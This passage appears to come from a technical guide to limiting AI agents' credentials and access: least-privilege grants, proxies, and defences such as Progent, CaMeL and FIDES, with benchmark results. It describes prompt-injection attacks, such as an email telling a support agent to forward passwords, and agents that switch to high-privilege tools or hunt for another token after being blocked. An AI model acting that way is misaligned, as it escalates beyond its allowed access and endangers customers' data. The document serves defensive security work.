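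The number of exposed customer records depends on how long the attack lasts. At 50 lookups a day, an attacker could read 1,500 records in 30 days and would need more than eight years to read all 150,000. Detection could plausibly take ten days. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August 2025, about ten days after the thief first logged in. Sophos (2026) reports that 14 per cent of organisations that had suffered an identity breach failed to detect and stop their most serious attack before it did damage. Those with 100 to 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to fail as mid-sized ones.

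The database must enforce the limit of 50. If 50 is just the number of lookups the agent usually makes, an attacker can make more. At one lookup a second, a program could go through all 150,000 records in less than two days, even though the credential permits only one customer at a time.

### Why counts are not harm

One spreadsheet of employees' bank details might matter more than the other 11,999 files if those were all old presentations. Sensitive files are common in stolen data. Digitalisation World's *The growing risk of breach insights* describes how the company Lab 1 analysed 141 million leaked files from 1,297 breaches. Lab 1 found financial documents in 93 per cent of the breaches, personnel data in 82 per cent, and bank account numbers, which criminals use to redirect payments, in 36 per cent.

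Counting operations has the same problem. Xu compared 150 pairs of Google grants. Both grants in a pair were enough for the same task, but neither allowed everything the other did. Xu scored each grant by the number of operations it allows, how many of those change something, the number of services it covers and whether it includes administrative functions. For 28.7 per cent of the pairs, two of these measures disagreed about which grant was smaller.

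In one of Xu's Microsoft examples, an administrator can let an application manage other applications' registrations by granting `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which can make changes. The administrator could instead grant a pair of permissions that reaches 297 endpoints, only 20 of which can make changes. The pair is probably the better choice for a company that fears sabotage, but a company that fears leaks should check what the extra endpoints reveal.

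Weights can help, but someone has to choose them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and say the result is not an estimate of loss. They handle confidentiality separately, because reading the canteen menu and reading the payroll both score 1 on this scale. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and limiting the total weight an agent can use. This protects a resource only if its weight is well chosen, and a payroll file with a weight of 0.01 would be almost unprotected.

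A simpler remedy is to write down the worst single item in each row of the estimate. The head of finance would probably need much less time to name the file they would least like to see published than anyone would need to weight 12,000 files. But people can only name files they know about, and the security company Thales reports that only 34 per cent of organisations know where all their data is (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*). Searching the files the agent can reach for words such as "salary", "passport" and "account number" may turn up some of the files people miss.

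### Ranking agents by worst case or expected loss

Estimating an expected loss works well when a company can measure the probabilities involved. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much an automated repair might disrupt other software. The system simulates the repair to see which services slow down or fail, weights each service by its traffic, and uses 50 past incidents to set the thresholds for low, medium and high risk.

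Few companies have 50 past attacks on their agents to learn from, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. Published injection rates can't replace this data, because the repeated-attempts formula needs the success rate of attacks on the company's own agent and the number of attempts that agent will face, and the company usually knows neither.

Small errors in these guesses can reverse a ranking. Suppose a company has two agents and, for simplicity, measures harm in customer records. The support agent exposes 500 records after its access is narrowed, and the company guesses that it has a 20 per cent chance of being successfully attacked this year, so its expected loss is 100 records. The reporting agent reads only documents written by staff but can open all 150,000 records, and nobody at the company can tell whether its chance of being successfully attacked is 1 in 2,000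 or 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 2,000, its expected loss is 75 records, and the support agent looks more urgent. At 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is 150 records, and the reporting agent looks more urgent.

Ranking agents by worst case avoids this problem, since the reporting agent exposes 300 times as many records whichever guess is right. It is the better way to decide which agents' access to narrow first, especially if the worst outcome could close the company. An expected loss can make such an outcome look tolerable by averaging it with many years in which nothing happens.

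Worst cases are less helpful for ranking agents when many agents have the same one. Half of a company's agents might be able to reach its cloud storage within a few steps, by using one credential to find the next. The administrator can then rank agents that outsiders can write to above those that read only staff documents, and agents that reach the storage directly above those that need three more credentials.

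Expected loss is more useful for frequent, minor mistakes that appear in the company's own logs. If the support agent misfiles 3 of 300 messages a day and each takes five minutes to fix, the fixes take 15 minutes a day. A person would need 50 minutes to check all 300 labels at ten seconds each, so checking would take longer than fixing the mistakes. The same calculation would be a poor reason to leave the agent's GitHub token in place, because an attacker with that token could change the code in 80 repositories, and the agent needs it only to file bug reports in one.

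## Replacing a broad credential with a narrower one

An administrator can narrow a credential in seven steps:

1. Write down the operations the task needs.
2. Find the grants that allow all of them.
3. Choose one of those grants.
4. Give the agent its own identity.
5. Limit the grant to named resources.
6. Shorten the credential's life.
7. Test what breaks, then revoke the old credential.

The support agent needs to read, label and move messages in one mailbox, look up the customer who sent each message, read the support documents, and add issues to one code repository. An administrator can list these needs from the job description and check the list against the services' logs. The logs may include operations the agent never needed, and they may miss a task that comes up once a quarter.

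Most of the old permissions are probably unused. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that people and programs used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held.

### Finding and choosing a grant

Let J be the set of operations the job needs. A grant F is sufficient if its authority footprint, A(F), includes every operation in J, or J ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F). Xu found several competing minimal grants for 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2 per cent of Google tasks.

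A program that lists and creates OAuth permission grants in a Microsoft directory can use either `Directory.ReadWrite.All` or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` as an application permission. The first gives access to 355 endpoints and the second to only 11, but each allows something the other doesn't.

The permission with 11 endpoints looks like the better choice. It still needs careful handling, because a program that can create permission grants can give applications more access. Microsoft rates both permissions at level 4, so its rating doesn't help in choosing between them. It gives the same level to 67.4 per cent of such competing pairs in one main type of access and 74.4 per cent in the other.

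To edit a message in a Teams channel, an application can use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. Xu built the tasks by grouping related requests in the published tables, so the percentages describe Microsoft's and Google's permissions, not how often working agents encounter this problem. Google's rate is probably lower because its scopes are finer. Microsoft could remove many of the conflicts by adding intermediate permissions.

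A company might ask a language model to choose which permissions to grant. Xu tested this with six models from six vendors. In the first experiment, the models made 1,176 choices among options that were all minimal. When they saw only the permissions' names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6 per cent of the time and the one with the most 20.6 per cent of the time. When Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the narrowest 79.9 per cent of the time. Three of the models then did so almost always, and the other three did so between 53.1 and 76.5 per cent of the time.

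Xu then mixed in grants that were larger than necessary and told the models to add as little authority as possible. They avoided the oversized grants in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 per cent they chose a grant when another option was as small or smaller on all four of Xu's measures of size.

These models chose from a complete list of workable grants. A model that must write its own request can also request too little access or invent a scope that doesn't exist. It is safer to calculate the list from the published tables, discard any grant that is worse than another in this way, and let the administrator choose from the rest based on which risks most concern the company.

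Many other services don't publish tables that make this possible. Xu examined 1,263 other API descriptions and found that their security fields mostly describe how a caller proves its identity, not what the caller may do. For those services, the administrator has to read the documentation and try the requests.

### Identity, resources and lifetime

Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent should have its own identity and act only under authority a user has delegated to it. For the support agent, the company can create a separate account with access to only the support mailbox and the support documents. The company can then tell from the logs which actions the agent took. It can also disable the account without locking out a clerk, and the agent gains no new access when the clerk joins another team.

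If several employees share an agent with its own identity, the system still has to check what each of them may see, or the agent becomes a confused deputy.

The next step is to limit the grant to particular mailboxes, folders or repositories, where the service allows this. The company currently files bug reports with a classic GitHub token that exposes all 80 of its repositories. It could instead install a GitHub App on only the repository where it files the reports, with permission to write issues. The app can keep requesting one-hour tokens with its private key, so the company has to protect that key as carefully as a long-lived token.

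A thief who copies a token at a random moment in its life has, on average, half of that life left to use it, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. A one-hour token that the Drift thief couldn't renew would have cut short the days of preparation at Cloudflare, but an attacker who already knew what to take could have exported the data before it expired.

### Testing what breaks

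The administrator should create the narrow credential while the old one still works, and test the agent with it on a copy of last month's mail. The test should include rare tasks such as the quarterly statistics. Some of the requests that are refused may be unnecessary, so the administrator should add permissions only for those the job needs. Once the tests pass, the administrator has to revoke the old credential, because a thief can use it until then.

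An administrator should also block a request on purpose to see whether the agent reports the refusal or looks for another token, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Leaving a broader tool within reach

Keeping a powerful tool available for emergencies means relying on the agent to prefer the narrow one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models for this preference with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

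In June 2026, six of the eleven models each used a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard tools in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models in October (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They also counted high-privilege calls made after the agent had tried every standard tool once. Those calls were needless too, since a second attempt would have worked. In some runs, they labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the agent to prefer low privilege and to retry at the same level before trying a higher one.

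| Model | Too early, June | Too early, October | Any high-privilege use, October | Any use with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

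Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3 per cent of the October scenarios, although it looks fairly restrained in the first two columns. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1 per cent of scenarios when no tool failed, so it mostly used them in response to errors.

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one standard tool, got an error, and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

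Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low rate partly because it usually tried each standard tool once and then reported the failure. As a result, it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 32.0 per cent with the instruction alone. For an agent with access to customer records, stopping to report an error is much better than looking for a more powerful tool.

Training helps more than a prompt, but not enough to rely on. Yang and colleagues trained three small models to retry standard tools, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of early high-privilege use from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. General safety training doesn't reliably have this effect. After training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B was much safer on a benchmark of harmful tasks, but its rate of early high-privilege use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

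Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, have since appeared and may behave better. Even so, if the job doesn't need the powerful tool, removing it has little downside and prevents the agent from choosing it after an error.

### Putting a proxy in front of a full-access key

Suppose the customer database offers only full-access keys. The company can put a proxy, a small program of its own, between the agent and the database:

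1. The proxy keeps the database key on a machine that the agent cannot read.
2. It offers the agent one operation, which is to look up the customer who sent a particular message.
3. The agent sends the message's identifier, along with a credential that works only at the proxy.
4. The proxy finds the sender's address in the mail system and checks that the agent has made fewer than 50 lookups that day.
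5. It queries the database and returns only the fields the agent needs, such as the customer's name and order status.

The agent never supplies a customer's name, so a malicious email cannot make it look up another customer. An attacker could still forge that customer's address, so the proxy should refuse mail that fails the mail system's sender checks.

A proxy can also enforce limits that a service's scopes don't offer. For example, Gmail's scope for labelling messages also allows sending mail, so a proxy could hold the Gmail token and let the agent only read and label messages. Someone who stole the agent's credential would then have the same limits.

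The full key still exists, and anyone who breaks into the proxy gets it. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar proxy that holds OAuth tokens for a website, and they accept that security depends on the proxy's integrity. If many agents share one proxy, the company has built a small integration broker and taken on much of a broker's risk.

The proxy can also become a confused deputy, since it has more authority than the agents that call it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) finds that common agent frameworks, by default, treat offering a tool as authorising its use. A proxy that passes on any query the agent writes has the same flaw, so it has to check the details of every request.

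All of this fails if the agent or a thief can bypass the proxy. An old setup script in the running example still contains the database key, so when the company installs the proxy, it should create a new key, give it only to the proxy and revoke the old one. The database will record every request under the proxy's key, so the proxy needs its own log of each agent's requests.

### Authorising one task at a time

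The support proxy enforces a rule that somebody wrote for one job. Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, works out the rules from each task the user submits. In their example, a user writes: if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs the text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts a "slice", which describes the call that the bank should expect. Chase's slice is a transfer to the user's Citi account of the balance divided by four, if the balance exceeds $1,000.
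3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records both the value and the request that produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the request. The amount and recipient both match, so Chase makes the payment.

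If a planted instruction changes the amount to $301 or names another recipient, the request no longer matches, so Chase asks the user. The agent cannot invent a different balance because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. When the tasks were completely worded, it let all 100 through without extra approval. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 led to a question for the user, usually because the task was vague or told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model.

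These are very good results, but the tasks suited the method. The user has to state the task clearly, the bank's model has to translate it correctly, and each service has to adopt PAuth or sit behind a proxy that does. The services can also read the user's task.

PAuth would suit only part of the support agent's work. A rule could allow the agent to look up the sender of the current message, because the mail service can confirm who that is. But the agent decides whether to label a message "refund" by reading it. PAuth treats a value that depends on a model's judgement as one that no rule can predict, so a person would have to approve every label. The company would do better to let the agent use any label from a fixed list.

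### Granting permissions during the work

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its services and holds the user's credentials, without requiring changes to the services. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan for each request. The program calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any not already approved. It then checks each call against the approved scopes before forwarding it.

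Zhu and colleagues tested this on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. MiniScope made the agent at most 7 per cent slower. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models reached 70 to 83 per cent of the best possible result and open ones 20 to 34 per cent. Using MiniScope's calculation, they also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

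MiniScope can be no more precise than the scopes it grants. For example, Gmail's scope for labelling messages also permits sending mail, so if a user approves it, an injected agent can do both. Where several minimal grants exist, MiniScope picks one using a scoring formula. Xu recommends showing the user the alternatives, since the formula may not reflect that user's concerns.

Permissions should also expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and borrows others for a limited time. The agent's owner sets the most it may borrow, and the organisation forbids certain combinations, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out in the same session. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

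The cost per minute rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the basic cost is

(sum of the borrowed permissions' weights) × 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Suppose a coding agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and must now fix a public repository. Reading the code has a weight of 1. One of the three forbidden properties is present, so φ is 1/3 and the cost is 1.5 units a minute. Writing has a weight of 3 and adds a way to send data out, which raises φ to 2/3. The cost of reading and writing together is then (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests add to the cost.

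In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, an agent that borrows read access for six minutes and then write access for another six uses 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. In another simulated task, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything.

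Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has tested the full system. They acknowledge that data can leak in seconds, so the ceiling matters more than the budget when the goal is to prevent theft. In October, they and Mauro Vallati reran ToolPrivBench, which gave a partial answer to whether agents respond to visible costs. The cost labels influenced the agents' choices, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of powerful tools, so the limits would have to be enforced outside the model.

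### What OAuth extensions and MCP rules add

Three extensions to OAuth can narrow a token or make it harder to steal.

| Extension | Effect on a thief who copies the token | Effect on an injected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Limits the thief to the new token's scopes, service and lifetime | Limits the agent in the same way |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Limits the thief to the details in the grant | Limits the agent in the same way |
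| Sender-bound tokens | Makes the copy useless without a separate key | None |

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, which can have fewer scopes or work at a different service. The new token can record both the employee and the agent acting for that employee. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the second agent can receive a narrower token. Ibrahim and Li point out that a long chain of agents needs many such tokens, and that each token's contents stay fixed even if circumstances change. In 2025 Microsoft had its own version, the on-behalf-of flow, and Google Cloud and Salesforce could exchange tokens from an outside identity provider for their own.

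Rich Authorization Requests suit fixed limits, such as one mailbox or one repository, better than amounts the agent has to calculate. The service must define which details it accepts and enforce them. Banks were the main users in 2025, and the eight workspace services compared earlier did not offer Rich Authorization Requests as a standard option for API access.

With a sender-bound token, the program signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects the token if the signature is missing or invalid. This would have helped in the Drift theft only if the thieves had been unable to also take or use the keys. Okta could issue such tokens in 2025, but the receiving service has to check the signatures. Ordinary API access to workspace services still mostly relied on bearer tokens.

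The rules for connectors changed in July 2026, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional, so an administrator cannot assume that a connector checks tokens just because it uses MCP. It also recommends that a connector running as a local program take its credentials from its environment, which is one of the places where an agent that runs code may find them.

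Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires a client to register separately with each authorization server and forbids it to reuse the resulting credentials elsewhere. This makes it harder for a malicious server to collect another server's credentials.

MCP's guidance recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. Descope, which sells login software, explains that a client doing this requests its existing scopes along with the new ones. An agent that needed to delete a file in March may therefore still be able to delete files in June, unless somebody removes the scope or the grant expires. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping to least privilege over a credential's whole life. An agent's access can keep growing even when each of its calls is correctly authorised.

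WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives an example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The request goes ahead, and MCP has no standard way for the server to check whether the user is still there.

An official MCP extension now lets companies use their sign-in system to control centrally which agents may use which connectors for which employees. Each connector's authorization server then issues its own limited tokens. Employees no longer see a consent screen for each connector, so they have far fewer chances to click "Allow All". However, one careless central policy could give every employee's agent too much access.

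### What narrower access costs

A narrow credential will sometimes block legitimate work. If the support agent fails on 2 of its 300 daily messages and a clerk spends five minutes on each, the company loses ten minutes a day. That time is worth losing to keep 150,000 customer records from an attacker. The tradeoff would change if the agent handled urgent medical requests, where a refusal at night might do more harm than a leak.

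Repeated consent requests are a more serious problem because someone who has approved the last 50 is unlikely to read the next one closely. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the type of user. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of their coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people would approve 93 per cent of attacks.

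The support agent's tasks are known in advance, so the administrator does most of the work once, when setting up the new credential. A general assistant is harder to restrict because it may summarise a contract in the morning and reorganise a shared folder in the afternoon.

Requesting permissions one step at a time can work well if the scopes are narrow. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's APIs, granting the agent the narrowest sufficient permission at each step. In at least 98.8 per cent of them, the agent ended with no more access than if it had known the whole task from the start. This result covers single workflows, so the company still has to revoke the permissions when each workflow ends.

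If a service cannot do that automatically, the company can give employees two assistants with separate credentials. One can read widely but cannot change anything or send data out, and the other can edit a few chosen folders. Employees have to switch assistants to reorganise a folder, but a malicious email that reaches the first assistant cannot make it delete the folder.

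## Restricting what the agent may do with its credential

Some agents need every permission they have. Suppose the company wants its support agent to answer customers as well as sort their mail. To write a useful answer, the agent searches earlier conversations for one where staff solved the same problem. It therefore has to read mail from strangers, read other customers' messages and send mail to outsiders. A narrower credential would stop it from doing one of these. Because it needs all three, Meta's Rule of Two would require someone to supervise it.

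An attacker now emails the company about a late parcel. Further down in the email, the attacker tells the agent to find messages in which other customers sent passwords and to forward those messages to another address. If the model obeys, the software around it determines whether the passwords leave the company.

### Rules for each tool call

The host can check every tool call against fixed rules before it attaches the credential. Ordinary code does the checking, so the wording of an email does not affect the result. For the support agent, the rules might allow searches of the support mailbox and replies to the message being handled, without extra recipients or attachments, and the host would refuse any other call.

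These rules stop the forwarded email because the destination address belongs to neither the sender nor anyone else the agent may write to. The attacker can get round them by asking the agent to put the passwords in its reply, which satisfies the rules because it goes to the person who wrote in.

A general assistant needs different rules for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first rule permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes rules that permit reading mail and posting to the user's own Slack account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the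 agent then posts the summary.

The injection might also manipulate the model that writes the rules, so Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one using a solver, a program that works out the consequences of logical conditions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any change that adds permissions needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office software, banking, travel and Slack. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

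*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) replicated part of the AgentDojo evaluation of Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found greater drawbacks. Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. An attack aimed at the model that writes the rules succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, possibly because its harmless-looking wording was also less likely to influence the agent. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

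*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger test, using a program that repeatedly improves its attacks based on which ones work. The attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

### Limits on where data can go, and how fast

If an agent works only for employees, the host can limit its mail to the company's own domain, which would stop the attack on the passwords. The support agent has to be able to write to anyone, but it doesn't need to open web pages, load images or link to other companies' sites. Blocking those actions would block the routes that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used to send data out, as long as no approved address passes data on. An attacker could still get data out through the agent's reply.

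A proxy that holds the agent's key should also fix the destination of each request. Otherwise, a compromised agent could make the proxy send the key to an attacker's server, as a Sophos employee pointed out in SC Media in 2026.

A filter could search outgoing replies for passwords. It would catch a password copied exactly but could easily miss one the agent spelled out in words.

Rate limits reduce the amount of data an attacker can steal, but they don't prevent theft. Suppose the agent may read ten earlier messages and send one reply for each incoming email, and handles at most five emails a day from any one address. An attacker with one address could extract 50 messages a day and would need 40 days to copy a mailbox of 2,000. An attacker with 40 addresses could do it in one day, so the company also needs a limit on the total from all senders. Neither limit helps if the password the attacker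 wants is in the first ten messages the agent reads.

### Approval by a person

A clerk who read every reply before it went out would probably notice if one contained another customer's password. Reading 300 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests sorting actions by risk. The agent can read unrestricted data without asking. It asks for a quick confirmation before changing something in the user's own workspace on the basis of untrusted data, and it needs stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Every customer reply falls into the last group, so the scheme saves the support team no work. The company could exempt replies that draw only on the sender's own messages and published help pages, and have a clerk check the rest, which would include the reply the attacker wants.

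Clerks may approve replies by habit, as people do with consent requests, so it helps to require approval rarely. In Progent's tests, only 6 per cent of rule changes added permissions and so needed approval. When a person reviewed those changes and the initial rules, no attack succeeded, though a reviewer in an experiment is likely to be more attentive than a busy clerk.

The 1.0 per cent result is better evidence because a simulated user approved every request in that test. Progent still blocked most attacks, since the model that wrote the rules seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. A careless approver would matter much more with a model that was easier to fool.

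The approval screen should show the clerk the reply's real recipient and full text, taken from the tool call. If it shows the agent's own description instead, an injected agent can describe a list of passwords as delivery information.

### Separate models for reading and acting

The company can also split the work between two models. The first reads the new email and the earlier conversations. It has no tool for sending anything and can answer only with a number from 1 to 40, which identifies one of the support team's standard solutions. The second model sees the customer's email and the chosen solution and writes a reply. Ordinary code sends that reply to the customer.

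The attacker's email reaches both models and may manipulate both, but the first model can't send the passwords and the second never receives them. A number from 1 to 40 carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. A random ten-character password drawn from 64 possible characters has 60 bits. Even an attacker who completely controlled the first model would therefore need at least 12 replies to extract one, which is slow enough for rate limits to work well.

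The second model might still write something false or promise a refund in the company's name. Narisetty and colleagues list harmful text among the problems that checks on actions do not address. The separation also depends on the first model's answer being a number. If the first model could write a summary for the second, that summary could contain the passwords and the attacker's instructions.

### How CaMeL plans before it reads

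The two-model arrangement suits a job that stays the same. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends it to an assistant that gets a different request each time. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to summarize this week's complaints and send the summary to Priya, the head of support. The attacker's email is one of the complaints.

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
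2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps the emails in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The summary is based on customers' emails, so it keeps their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their origins against the company's policy. Priya may read customers' mail, so the summary goes out.

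The attacker cannot add a step that forwards passwords, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The email can still distort the summary and, if the program has branches, such as one for urgent complaints, influence which branch runs.

The policy check matters when the program takes an argument from untrusted text. If the clerk had asked for the summary to go to "the address in the latest complaint", the plan itself would include sending mail to the attacker. The policy can still block the email because the address came from an outsider.

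Some information can leak without passing through an argument. Tallam and Miller describe a program that makes one harmless request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

### How well CaMeL works

Narisetty and colleagues report the original result with OpenAI's o3 model, in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, and none of the attacks of the type it was designed to stop succeeded.

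In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
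| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the largest difference to the older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against assuming that it would resist attacks designed for it. They also set no data policies, so the figures measure only the protection from planning in advance.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that more capable models are better at planning without seeing the data.

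The few attacks that succeeded passed from one agent to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent has the data summarised and puts the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and emails the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent has kept to its own rules. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass data separately from instructions, none of the attacks succeeded.

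Other independent tests also found that CaMeL is effective against attacks but prevents the agent from doing much of its ordinary work. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared on five models, it was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it reduced ordinary work the most. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks. A filter that used a language model to remove suspicious instructions let 7.5 per cent of attacks through but completed 90 per cent of the tasks, so it may suit an agent that can do little harm. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the sample may have been as small as 40 cases.

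Few companies can simply turn on CaMeL. According to the SC Media article, no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted it. Progent is easier to add because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks where data came from but lets the agent choose its steps as it goes along. Every piece of data x has a label R(x), the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines x with y, the result has the label

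R(x) ∩ R(y)

so only people who could read both may read the result. A second label records whether the data is trusted, and a result counts as trusted only if everything that went into it was.

FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if trusted data alone led to it, and may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

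The second rule stops the reply that the fixed rules for tool calls let through. Suppose Ann, a customer, sent the support team a password. Ann and staff may read her message, and the attacker and staff may read the attacker's email. Only staff may read a reply based on both, so FIDES will not send it to the attacker. It can still send the attacker a reply based on the attacker's email and the public refund policy.

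The label would also block a harmless reply that explained how staff had fixed Ann's printer, because FIDES doesn't check whether the text reveals anything confidential. The company could have a clerk approve such replies, or publish the solution as a help page that anyone may read.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model but keeps the agent useful by letting that model send limited queries to a quarantined model. If a user wants the agent to add any meeting requests in recent mail to the calendar, the planning model first queries whether there are any. It receives a yes or no, which is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

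In AgentDojo, 152 attacks on an ordinary GPT-4o agent succeeded. With policy checks, none did. The ordinary agent was just as safe once it had the same checks, but it could do much less work in three of the four settings:

| Tasks completed by GPT-4o | No checks | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
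| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

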